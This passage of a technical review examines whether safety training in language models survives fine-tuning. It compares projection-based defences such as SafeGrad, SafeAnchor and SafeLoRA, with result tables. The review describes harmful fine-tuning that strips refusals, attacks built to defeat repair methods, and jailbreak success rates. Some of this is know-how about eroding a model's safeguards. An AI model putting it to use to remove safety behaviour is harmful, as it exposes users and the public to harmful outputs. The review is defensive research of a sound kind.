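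Recomputing the sensitive direction solves the problem in this example. Between updates, the model moves in a straight line, in the direction that the safe curve had at the last update. Suppose x goes from 0 to 2 and the provider computes the direction at equal intervals along the way:

| Times the direction is computed | Final safety loss |
|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 |
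| 200 | 0.00005 |

Computing the direction n times divides the damage by n², so even a few refreshes help a lot. However, a refresh does not undo earlier damage. With two computations, the safety loss has already reached 0.125 when the second takes place. Returning to the safe curve requires a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, such as the safety gradient that SafeGrad adds to each update.

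### What the experiments behind the theory tested

Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power law in their experiments. They did not measure how the safety loss grew during training, and they did not run any defence that used projection.

They tested whether the Fisher matrix for safety is low-rank. For each weight matrix, they compressed the gradient on each of 100 safe answers to 4,096 numbers and calculated the Fisher matrix from the results. A few directions dominated in every layer. A matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so most of the 4,096 had to be zero whatever the data. The evidence for low rank is how quickly the other eigenvalues decrease from largest to smallest.

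They also tested whether movement along sensitive directions is associated with harm. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, ranging from dialogue summaries to openly harmful answers. For each run they computed an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, taking the Fisher matrix F from the model before fine-tuning. A judge model then rated answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

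In full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated harmless datasets from those that made the model more harmful. It failed on 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had selected for their damaging gradients. Training on these examples raised Llama's harmfulness rating from 1.11 to 3.70, but their overlap score was similar to that of harmless data. The score also depends on the finished weight change, so it can show that a damaging run moved along sensitive directions, but not whether curvature caused that movement.

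With LoRA, the overlap score had no clear relationship with harm. Springer and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model less reliable. If so, frozen directions would be least reliable in the kind of fine-tuning that most of these defences use. Not every LoRA run did damage, since Llama's rating stayed at 1.10 after training on maths problems or dialogue summaries.

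Recording the safety loss throughout a run would test the law directly. Early in the run, doubling the training time should multiply the loss by 16 if curvature causes the damage, or by about four if the task gradient has a component along the sensitive directions from the start.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* comes closest to a measurement of this kind. It tracks Qwen3-8B at every step of fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily along two directions associated with unsafe data. Early in the run, this movement grew quickly from 0 to 6.0, while the model's safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. The quick early movement suggests that the task gradient pointed partly in a dangerous direction from the start. However, these aren't the theorem's Fisher directions, so the result is only weak evidence against the theorem.

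The weights hardly moved along the paper's safety direction at any point in training, so a frozen projection that removed only that direction would have barely changed the run, even though safety was falling.

### SafeAnchor's refreshed subspace

SafeAnchor (Guo, Wu and Yiu, April 2026) offers better evidence on whether refreshing helps. Its main experiments use 5,000 training examples for each of three domains (medicine, law and code).

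SafeAnchor first calculates a Fisher matrix for each LoRA layer from the gradients on a set of safety examples. It protects the leading eigenvectors that account for 90% of the total, about eight per layer. In the layers the researchers examined most closely, those eight directions lie in a space of 131,072 trainable parameters.

With the eight directions as the columns of V, the projected task gradient is

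ĝ = g − (1 − α)VVᵀg

Setting α to zero gives ordinary projection. SafeAnchor instead uses α = max(0, 1 − 0.5T), where T is the sum of the layer's Fisher eigenvalues. In a layer with T = 2 or more, it removes the whole safety component. In a layer with T = 0.5, it removes only a quarter, on the assumption that the layer matters less for safety and fine-tuning should be able to change it more.

After each domain, SafeAnchor recomputes the Fisher matrix on the new model and adds the new directions to the old ones. It then reduces the combined set with a singular value decomposition, again keeping 90% of the total. The merged subspace therefore reflects the current model while retaining some information from the earlier one.

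Merging can also leave gaps in the protection. Suppose a layer had one protected direction, (1, 0), and the refresh finds (0.8, 0.6), which is 37 degrees away. The decomposition gives one direction halfway between the two, with exactly 90% of the total, and a perpendicular one with 10%. SafeAnchor would keep only the halfway direction, which is 18 degrees from both originals, so a task step could still have up to 32% of its length along either original.

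SafeAnchor has two further components that correct damage that gets past the projection. The first is a KL penalty on safety prompts, with a weight of 0.1. It penalises departures from the model's behaviour before training on the current domain, so it also preserves any damage from earlier domains. The second component measures refusals on 200 harmful prompts after each domain. If refusals have fallen more than 5% below their original level, SafeAnchor trains for 200 steps on a mix of safety and task data.

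The main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, after all three domains, were:

| Method | Safety score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Safety examples mixed into each domain | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| Full projection (α = 0) | 79.6 | 58.3 |
| Adaptive projection | 82.4 | 60.8 |
| Adaptive projection and KL penalty | 83.7 | 61.1 |
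| Complete SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |
| Complete SafeAnchor without refreshing | 80.1 | 61.0 |

Refreshing the subspace adds 5.1 points, several times the standard deviation of about one point between repeated runs. So the directions go out of date, but slowly enough to remain useful. With the subspace frozen for three domains, the method still prevented 76% of the safety loss caused by plain LoRA, compared with 87% when the subspace was refreshed. Freezing may do more harm when projection is used alone, because the frozen version kept the KL penalty and the monitor, which could repair some of the damage from outdated directions.

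The advantage over other methods was similar on Mistral-7B, where safety started at 88.7 and ended at 82.6 with SafeAnchor, 63.8 with SafeGrad and 39.2 with plain LoRA. SafeAnchor's final score on Llama varied only between 83.9 and 85.2 across all six possible orders of the domains.

The monitor started a repair in only 3 of 15 cases, one after law and two after code, and it seems to have missed some of the damage. According to the appendix, the trigger level was 86.8 and every repair brought the model back to about 89, so all five runs should have ended at 86.8 or higher, but their average final safety score was 85.2. This may be because the monitor checks only refusals, while the safety score also includes truthfulness and bias.

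### How often the SafeGrad baseline was updated

SafeAnchor leads SafeGrad by 18 points, but Guo, Wu and Yiu don't make clear how often they recomputed SafeGrad's safety gradient. They say it is "recomputed per domain step", and elsewhere in the paper "step" often means the whole adaptation to one domain, which takes about 938 training steps. If they recomputed the gradient only once per domain, the lead doesn't show that refreshing a subspace between tasks works better than recomputing one gradient at every training step.

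If that is the meaning here, the baseline used each safety gradient for hundreds of steps instead of one, and its score of 67.4 would be weak evidence about SafeGrad as Yi and colleagues designed it. The results in medicine, the first domain, give a small clue. SafeGrad's KL loss has a gradient of zero on an unchanged model, so computing it only at the start would have provided no protection in medicine. But safety fell to 84.1 after medicine with SafeGrad, compared with 78.3 with plain LoRA. The baseline must therefore have either updated its gradient during training or used a different safety loss.

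Even if the baseline did update at every step, comparing the two methods would not isolate the effect of timing because they differ in too many other ways. SafeAnchor protects about eight directions per layer instead of one, projects whether or not the gradients conflict, and has a monitor. A fair test would use the same subspace and safety loss in every run and change only how often the provider recomputes the directions.

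### Five domains in a row

An appendix extends the experiment to finance and science. Safety after each domain was:

| Method | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeGrad | 84.1 | 76.2 | 67.4 | 60.5 | 54.3 |
| SafeAnchor | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

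SafeAnchor loses about two points per domain. At that rate, SafeAnchor would take around 24 domains to do as much damage as plain LoRA does in three. But the loss doesn't appear to be stopping, so a provider who keeps adapting the same model would eventually have to restore its safety training.

None of the methods shows damage accelerating from one domain to the next as the fourth-power law of Springer and colleagues would suggest. That law covers only the early part of training on a single task, so these results don't refute it, but they suggest that it predicts damage poorly over a long series of tasks.

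### How far the safety subspace turned

Guo, Wu and Yiu also measured how much the protected subspace changed, using the principal angles between two subspaces. These angles are found by pairing each direction in one subspace with the closest available direction in the other. The cosine of each angle ranges from 0 for orthogonal directions to 1 for directions that coincide. The measurements cover one kind of weight matrix in each of Llama's 32 layers.

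| Comparison | Mean cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after medicine | 0.91 | 24° |
| Before and after law | 0.89 | 27° |
| Before and after code | 0.87 | 30° |
| Original model and final model | 0.82 | 35° |
| Two random subspaces | 0.006 | 90° |

The researchers emphasise that these subspaces are far more alike than random ones. But protection depends on how much of the new subspace the old one misses. If every pair had a cosine of 0.82, about a third of the squared length of each new direction would lie outside the original subspace (1 − 0.82² = 0.33). After medicine alone, the figure would be 17%. A frozen projection would still cover most of the new subspace, which is consistent with the modest harm from not refreshing the projection.

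The true rotation may be larger than the table in the appendix shows, because the table appears to compare the merged subspaces rather than the ones computed afresh from each new model. Merging combines old directions with new ones, so a merged subspace stays closer to its predecessor. In the example with (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the sensitive direction turned by 37 degrees but the merged one by only 18. Comparing the fresh subspaces directly would show the true rotation.

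Protected directions can also become outdated without rotating, if their importance changes. Guo and colleagues measured the largest eigenvalue of the safety Fisher matrix before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. It became 11.2 times as large in one part of the last layer but fell in the middle layers. On science questions, the eigenvalue in that same part of the last layer became only 1.2 times as large.

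These figures describe the strength of the most sensitive direction, not where it points. In the two-weight model, they correspond to an increase in λ rather than a bend in the safe curve. An 11-fold increase makes the same small drift 11 times as damaging. It could also change which directions are worth protecting. Suppose a direction accounts for 5% of a layer's sensitivity before fine-tuning, so the provider leaves it out of the protected subspace. If its eigenvalue grew 11.2 times and the others stayed the same, it would account for 37%, and a frozen subspace would still exclude it.

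### Evidence that the directions are stable

Two papers on repairing fine-tuned models report that the structure of safety survives fine-tuning. *LSSF* makes the more direct claim, that the low-rank safety subspace stays stable. The method collects each layer's outputs on 128 harmful prompts in the safety-trained model and finds their main directions. It also trains that model on 500 harmful examples and reverses the resulting weight change to get a "safety vector". It then projects this vector onto the main directions and adds the result to the fine-tuned model.

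After training on 50,000 news-classification examples with harmful data mixed in, Llama-3.1-8B refused 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. Repairing the model by adding the safety component raised refusals to 100% and lowered classification accuracy from 86% to 85%. After all the weights were trained on medical conversations, the repair raised refusals from 11% to 99%.

The paper infers stability from this success without measuring any angles. But a repair can succeed even when the sensitive direction has turned. In the two-weight model with k = 0.1, the fixed projection left the weights at (2, 0), where the safety loss was 2.0. Increasing y by 0.2, a move along the original direction, returns the weights to the safe curve and reduces the loss to zero, even though freezing that direction had failed to prevent the damage.

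Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, measured each model's loss on 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. For six models, the correlation between the original and fine-tuned losses was between 0.77 and 0.995. On examples from the fine-tuning task, it was between 0.01 and 0.55. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning leaves safety mechanisms structurally intact.

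A high correlation only means that the examples with the highest losses before fine-tuning still tend to have the highest losses afterwards. If the losses on three harmful answers fell from 8, 9 and 10 to 2, 3 and 4, the correlation would be 1, even though all three answers had become far more probable. The correlation also doesn't show which weight directions affect the losses.

Bach and colleagues also mapped the loss of Llama-3-8B over a grid of small weight changes in two directions. The curvature of the map differed between the original and fine-tuned models by 1.46% on harmful content and by 20.37% on general data. The small difference on harmful content doesn't show that the sensitive directions stayed fixed, because the two directions were chosen separately for each model, using its own gradients. If the sensitive directions had turned, the chosen directions could have turned with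 them, and the maps would still look alike. Two directions are also a tiny sample of the weight space.

Their repair method doesn't depend on the old directions staying valid, because it computes a new gradient at the fine-tuned weights to make harmful answers less probable. It multiplies this gradient by the inverse of a curvature matrix, calculated mainly from examples on which the provider wants to preserve performance. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, a gradient of (1, 1) becomes a step of (0.01, 1), so the weights move very little in the direction where a change would most harm the task. The share of harmful answers was 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 8.1% and 3.4% for SaLoRA. These results are a reason to use up-to-date curvature, whether or not the original safety directions remain valid.

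### An apparent collapse in a guard model

The most extreme evidence against stability comes from Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*. They fine-tuned three guard models, which screen requests before another model answers them. They used LoRA on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples and tracked how each model's internal activations separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

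Granite Guardian, a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM, refused 85% of harmful prompts before fine-tuning and none afterwards. All of its answers became ambiguous, meaning they neither refused nor helped. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models arrange the same inputs, was 0 between the original and fine-tuned versions. The distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts also fell to 0.

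A distance of exactly zero is a far more extreme result than a rotation of the subspace. It suggests that the layer gave the same output for every prompt or that the measurement failed. The run used a low learning rate and lasted only about 190 steps, so a numerical fault seems at least as likely as a general weakness in how guard models represent safety. Hossain and colleagues do not report whether the fine-tuned model could still do anything useful, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

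The behavioural test also used only 20 harmful prompts, so 85% means 17 refusals. It detected refusals by keyword, although guard models normally label requests. LlamaGuard "refused" only one of the 20 prompts before fine-tuning and three afterwards. The internal changes in LlamaGuard and WildGuard were much smaller than in Granite Guardian, with a CKA score of 0.83 for both. WildGuard did become less safe on a larger test, where its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%.

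The defence in the same paper is some evidence that frozen directions can remain useful. It records 32 directions per layer in the original model's activations and never recomputes them. During fine-tuning, it penalises changes in activations along those directions and strengthens the penalty when the task and safety gradients conflict. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 15 of the 20 prompts and its CKA score was 0.98. WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, below its level before fine-tuning. These results don't show that a frozen weight projection would do as well, because the directions are in activations rather than weights and the penalty also trains the model on safety prompts.

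## Whether safety can be separated from what the task needs

The fourth premise is that the model can learn the task without updates along the protected directions. Safety is separable from a task if removing certain directions from the task updates preserves refusals and only slightly reduces task performance. For example, suppose fine-tuning raises a model's maths accuracy from 20% to 30% and its harmful score from 2% to 12%. If adding a defence changes these results to 29% and 4%, it keeps 90% of the accuracy gain and prevents 80% of the increase in harmful score.

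Almost any way of weakening an update will prevent some damage, so these shares mean little by themselves. A defence that relies on special directions should do better than one that removes the same amount of the update at random.

### Testing the alignment directions

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they computed the singular value decomposition of the alignment difference, here the change from the unaligned base model to the released chat model. They took the k strongest directions as a candidate safety subspace.

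They then trained each chat model on 20,000 maths problems and, in a separate run, on 4,000 harmful answers. If P is the projection onto the subspace and Δ is the weight change from one of these runs, the share of the change inside the subspace is

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

This share was no larger for harmful training than for maths, as it should have been if the subspace were specific to safety. In both cases the share grew in proportion to the number of directions, and random subspaces of the same size gave the same result.

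The directions differed in how strongly they affected behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues added only PΔ back to the chat model, using either the strongest half of the alignment directions or a random half. The harm figures are average ratings by GPT-4o-mini, from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

| Model | Maths accuracy before and after training | Top half kept | Random half kept | Harm before and after training | Top half kept | Random half kept |
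|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47%, 61% | 55% | 53% | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.92 | 1.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61%, 72% | 65% | 64% | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.81 | 1.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74%, 81% | 76% | 75% | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.66 | 1.48 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13%, 36% | 25% | 22% | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.51 | 3.34 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20%, 30% | 26% | 25% | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.61 | 2.15 |

In every model, the top half preserved more of both the maths gain and the harm than the random half did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that directions that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour. In their view, any kind of training has a large effect in these directions.

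In four of the five models, the top half produced about twice as much extra harm as the random half, but in most models it produced only 1.2 to 1.3 times as much extra accuracy. This is weak evidence that the alignment directions are partly specific to harm, because the accuracies are rounded to whole points.

A second experiment more closely resembled a projection defence. The researchers made a fifth of the training data harmful, then removed the alignment directions from the finished weight change. This worked worse than removing random directions, because accuracy fell faster as they removed more directions, while harm fell at about the same rate.

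In tests on two of the Qwen models, general knowledge scores stayed stable and the models rarely refused harmless prompts, so neither a general loss of ability nor over-refusal explains the result. Projecting one layer at a time didn't separate safety from maths either, although Cai and colleagues found that conflict varies between attention heads, which are much smaller than layers.

### Overlap in weights and activations

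A safety subspace might still exist outside the alignment directions. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different weight changes. For each change, they kept just enough directions to account for a chosen share of its squared length. They measured overlap with the same formula as *Safety at One Shot*, which gives 0 for orthogonal sets and 1 when the larger set covers the smaller. For random sets, the expected value is the size of the larger set divided by the number of dimensions.

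All the pairs overlapped more than random subspaces would. In the chat models, the maths and harmful changes overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful changes were not the closest pair in any layer. If safety had its own subspace, the alignment and harmful changes should overlap most, since they push safety in opposite directions.

This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the changes. The maths and harmful runs started from the chat model and used the same training settings, while the alignment change started from the base model and came from the developer's much longer training.

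A task update and a safety gradient also don't have to conflict when their subspaces overlap. Suppose the task update is a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the safety gradient has rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). Both matrices use both output directions, so their overlap is 1, and removing that subspace would delete the whole task update. But their inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the update leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order, and SafeGrad would not remove any of it.

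The activation test used 5,000 maths problems and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The activations for all three again overlapped more than they would by chance. In some models, the maths problems overlapped with a harmful set more than the two harmful sets overlapped with each other, so harmful prompts don't seem to occupy a separate region of activation space.

However, two groups of prompts can share a subspace and still be easy to tell apart. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained a linear classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it after harmful fine-tuning. It still scored at least 0.89 at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers trained on base models, which had no safety training, scored 0.91 to 0.94, almost as high as the 0.95 to 0.98 for those trained on aligned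 models. The model can therefore represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests without refusing the harmful ones.

### Fixed subspaces and recomputed gradients

These results most weaken the case for methods that take a fixed subspace from the difference between aligned and unaligned model weights and treat it as specific to safety. SafeLoRA is the clearest example. The results also cast doubt on *LSSF*'s claim to have isolated a low-rank safety component.

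Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a given model can have directions that strongly control refusal, but they dispute the stronger claim that these form a stable subspace which encodes only safety. This objection matters less for SafeGrad and A-GEM, which recompute the safety gradient at every step and so don't require a permanent safety subspace. They only require the task gradient to keep most of its useful part after losing its component along the current safety gradient.

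There is some evidence that blocking a single fixed direction can work in a particular setting. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations that points back towards its behaviour before alignment. Blocking movement along this direction cut harmfulness from 19% to 8.5%, with little loss in task performance. The paper does not claim that this is the only safety direction.

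Removing directions after training is also a harsher test than blocking updates along them during training. Suppose a task needs two weights, a and b, to add up to 1. Both start at zero, and a is protected. Ordinary training moves both to 0.5, so removing the change in a afterwards leaves the task half learned. If the provider blocks changes to a from the start, training moves b to 1 and the model learns the whole task.

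The updates that a projection allows for learning the task can also undo safety training when some of the data is harmful. Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, a simple projection that removes every update to those weights, and then trained the model on 100 examples. When five were harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% without freezing. It also learned most of the task, with a loss of 1.52 to 1.56 on new examples, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 without freezing and 1.94 before training. With 15 harmful examples and the same layers frozen, the model learned the task just as well but refused only 8% to 14% of harmful requests.

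Freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network gave almost no protection with five harmful examples, so the choice of layers mattered. The task did not require changing the first 18 layers, but when all 100 examples were harmful, refusals disappeared even with those layers frozen, and the damage appeared in later layers instead.

### How much projection costs the task

Several projection methods reportedly reduce task performance very little. SafeGrad lowered the score on film reviews by less than one percentage point. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GuardSpace scored 28% on grade-school maths, compared with 26% for AsFT.

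A loss in performance is hard to detect on these tasks because fine-tuning may add little. A model may already be good at classifying film reviews, and Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model in that GuardSpace test, improved by only ten points when Ponkshe and colleagues trained it on maths. If GuardSpace's training brought a similar gain, a one-point loss would be a tenth of that gain.

Larger drops in task performance have appeared where models learned more. For example, SafeGrad lost nine points on maths in one outside test, and AsFT lost 16 or more in another. SafeAnchor also did worse on its tasks with strict projection than with the adaptive version.

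The best evidence across different tasks concerns SafeLoRA. Unlike SafeGrad, it keeps the part of an update that lies along directions taken from the alignment difference. After ordinary LoRA training, it compares each layer's projected update with the original and uses the projected version only if their similarity is below a threshold. This requires no safety examples or further training.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA on four harmless tasks and reported the most accurate SafeLoRA model and the safest one for each task. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, with the harmful score in brackets.

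| Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | SafeLoRA, most accurate | SafeLoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reading questions | 72.0% (5.1%) | 90.8% (7.8%) | 90.7% (10.0%) | 90.4% (7.1%) |
| School science, multiple choice | 76.4% (5.1%) | 85.6% (6.5%) | 85.6% (5.2%) | 82.8% (1.8%) |
| Grade-school maths | 45.9% (5.1%) | 68.5% (6.9%) | 67.8% (3.2%) | 49.7% (2.5%) |
| Science problems with reasoning | 48.1% (5.1%) | 74.1% (3.6%) | 69.9% (6.7%) | 67.7% (3.3%) |

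On grade-school maths, the most accurate SafeLoRA model halved the harmful score and lost less than a point of accuracy. The safest model lowered the harmful score by only another 0.7 points but lost 83% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. On science reasoning, SafeLoRA lowered accuracy by at least four points, even though ordinary LoRA had already made the model safer than it was before fine-tuning.

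The effect on task accuracy also depends on the model. The smaller Llama-3.2-1B lost at least eight points on science reasoning, more than a quarter of what it had gained. With SafeLoRA, both Qwen models became more accurate at grade-school maths, by five to six points for the best version. Ordinary LoRA may have changed their weights more than the task required, so that a smaller change worked better.

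Even grade-school maths may be too easy a test. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that they may have underestimated accuracy because of differences in answer format, so some of the apparent gain could come from learning the format. A harder test would train a model on something it can barely do at first, such as working in an unfamiliar language, and measure how much of the improvement remains when the defence is applied.

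Whether safety can be separated from what the task needs probably depends on the task. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on the trade-off between safety and capability for two kinds of safety-aware fine-tuning. It examines how the trade-off depends on the shape of the safety loss and on two factors that change with the customer's task, data similarity and context overlap.

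### Shrinking the update as a control

Projection changes an update's direction and makes the update shorter. Shortening an update can improve the balance between safety and task performance even if its direction stays the same.

Suppose the task loss and the safety loss are both quadratic along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned weights, with the safety loss lowest at the start and the task loss lowest at the end. Keeping a fraction f of the weight change then preserves 1 − (1 − f)² of the task improvement and leaves f² of the safety damage. Halving the change keeps 75% of the improvement and 25% of the damage. This requires no safety data or protected direction, because the first part of the change helps the task most and harms safety least.

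Some of Ponkshe and colleagues' results with random projections fit this pattern. When they trained Llama-2-7B on the mixture of maths and harmful data and kept a random three quarters of the directions, the model retained 80% of its accuracy gain but only 48% of the increase in harm. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same treatment kept only about 14% of the accuracy gain and about 40% of the harm, so shrinking the update doesn't always give a good trade-off.

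A fair test therefore compares the projected update with the original update shrunk to the same length. Lee and colleagues ran this test for a projection modelled on SafeLoRA, applied to versions of Llama-3.1-8B that harmful fine-tuning had damaged. Each range covers two or three training runs.

| Type of harmful fine-tuning | Refusals without repair | After projection | After shrinking to the same length |
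|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, more of each layer trained | 0% | 88% to 96% | 48% to 78% |
| Ordinary, attention weights only | 0% | 80% to 94% | 28% to 70% |
| First attack designed to defeat another repair | 0% | 94% to 98% | 94% to 98% |
| Second attack designed to defeat another repair | 2% to 6% | 92% to 94% | 92% to 94% |

Shrinking matched projection for the two specially designed attacks, but both treatments restored refusals to about the level of the undamaged model and neither could have done much better, so the tie doesn't show that direction never matters. For ordinary harmful fine-tuning, direction mattered, as shrinking achieved roughly half to two thirds as much as projection.

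Shrinking works so well here because this projection removes most of the update. Lee and colleagues multiply the update by VVᵀ/σ₁², where V is the alignment difference and σ₁ is its largest singular value. If V has singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the update keeps all of its component along the first direction, a quarter along the second and a hundredth along the third. In the experiment, 8% to 17% of the update's length remained. The adapters contained only harmful training, so the experiment didn't measure how much of a useful task would have survived.

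The advantage of projection over shrinking also conflicts with the first experiment by Ponkshe and colleagues, in which keeping the alignment directions preserved more harm than keeping random ones. Lee and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and counted refusals, while Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights and rated the harm in answers. Either difference might explain the conflict, and testing both projections on the same models would help settle it.

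These results concern projection after training, so they don't show that shrinking the update would work as well as SafeGrad or GuardSpace. When the task and safety gradients have a cosine of −0.16, SafeGrad's projection shortens the task gradient by only about 1%, which is too little to explain its benefit. But the added safety gradient may keep the weights closer to where they started, and GuardSpace's restrictions could do the same. AsFT is an even more obvious candidate for this effect, because its penalty grows with distance from the starting weights.

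Every projection study should therefore include a control with matched task accuracy. For methods that project during training, researchers could fine-tune a second model without projection and lower the learning rate, stop earlier or shrink the finished update until its task accuracy matches the defended model's, then compare the two models' safety. Shrinking the gradient would not work with AdamW because the optimizer's rescaling would largely cancel the change.

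### Learning rate, batch size and the number of steps

Training settings alone can account for much of the safety loss from fine-tuning on harmless data. *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) varied the learning rate, batch size, number of passes through the data, and gradient accumulation, which averages the gradients from several small batches before each update. Gentler updates generally preserved more safety but slowed learning, so the researchers added passes to compensate.

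The main results for Llama-2-7B-Chat also include three other methods. Among them are replay, which mixes safety examples into training, and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10.

| Method | Dolly: attack success | Dolly: conversation score | Alpaca: attack success | Alpaca: conversation score |
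|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 16.0% | 4.46 | 18.5% | 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.6% | 4.89 | 8.1% | 4.67 |
| Replay | 4.8% | 4.30 | 9.8% | 4.97 |
| A-GEM | 0.6% | 3.81 | 2.3% | 4.16 |
| Weight averaging | 2.7% | 4.33 | 3.1% | 5.38 |

Better settings cut attack success by 71% on Dolly and 56% on Alpaca, without any safety examples. They did slightly better than replay on both datasets. A-GEM protected refusals best, but its conversation scores were about 15% lower than those from ordinary fine-tuning. On complex but harmless prompts, the Dolly model scored 80.5% after ordinary training, 74.8% with the best settings and 67.6% with A-GEM.

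A projection study that uses harsh training settings can therefore make its method look more necessary than it is. Kim and colleagues don't report results for A-GEM with the best settings, so it isn't clear how much projection would help there, or whether it would still reduce task performance.

In some tests, how far fine-tuning moves the weights seems to matter more than the exact direction. Models whose weights had moved further from the original tended to have higher attack success rates. Adding random noise to the weights also destroyed refusals before it did comparable damage to conversation scores. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones, which is the same as shrinking the update, reduced attack success while conversation scores stayed fairly steady.

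Gentler settings have limits, though. With Dolly, they cut the attack success rate on Phi-3 for plain harmful requests from 49% to 18.3%, which is still high. For Llama, the success rate with jailbreak prompts fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. A lower learning rate may also reduce task accuracy somewhat, as the results in *DataRx* suggest. Kim and colleagues also studied mostly harmless data, and gentler settings may do much less when a customer's dataset contains many harmful examples.
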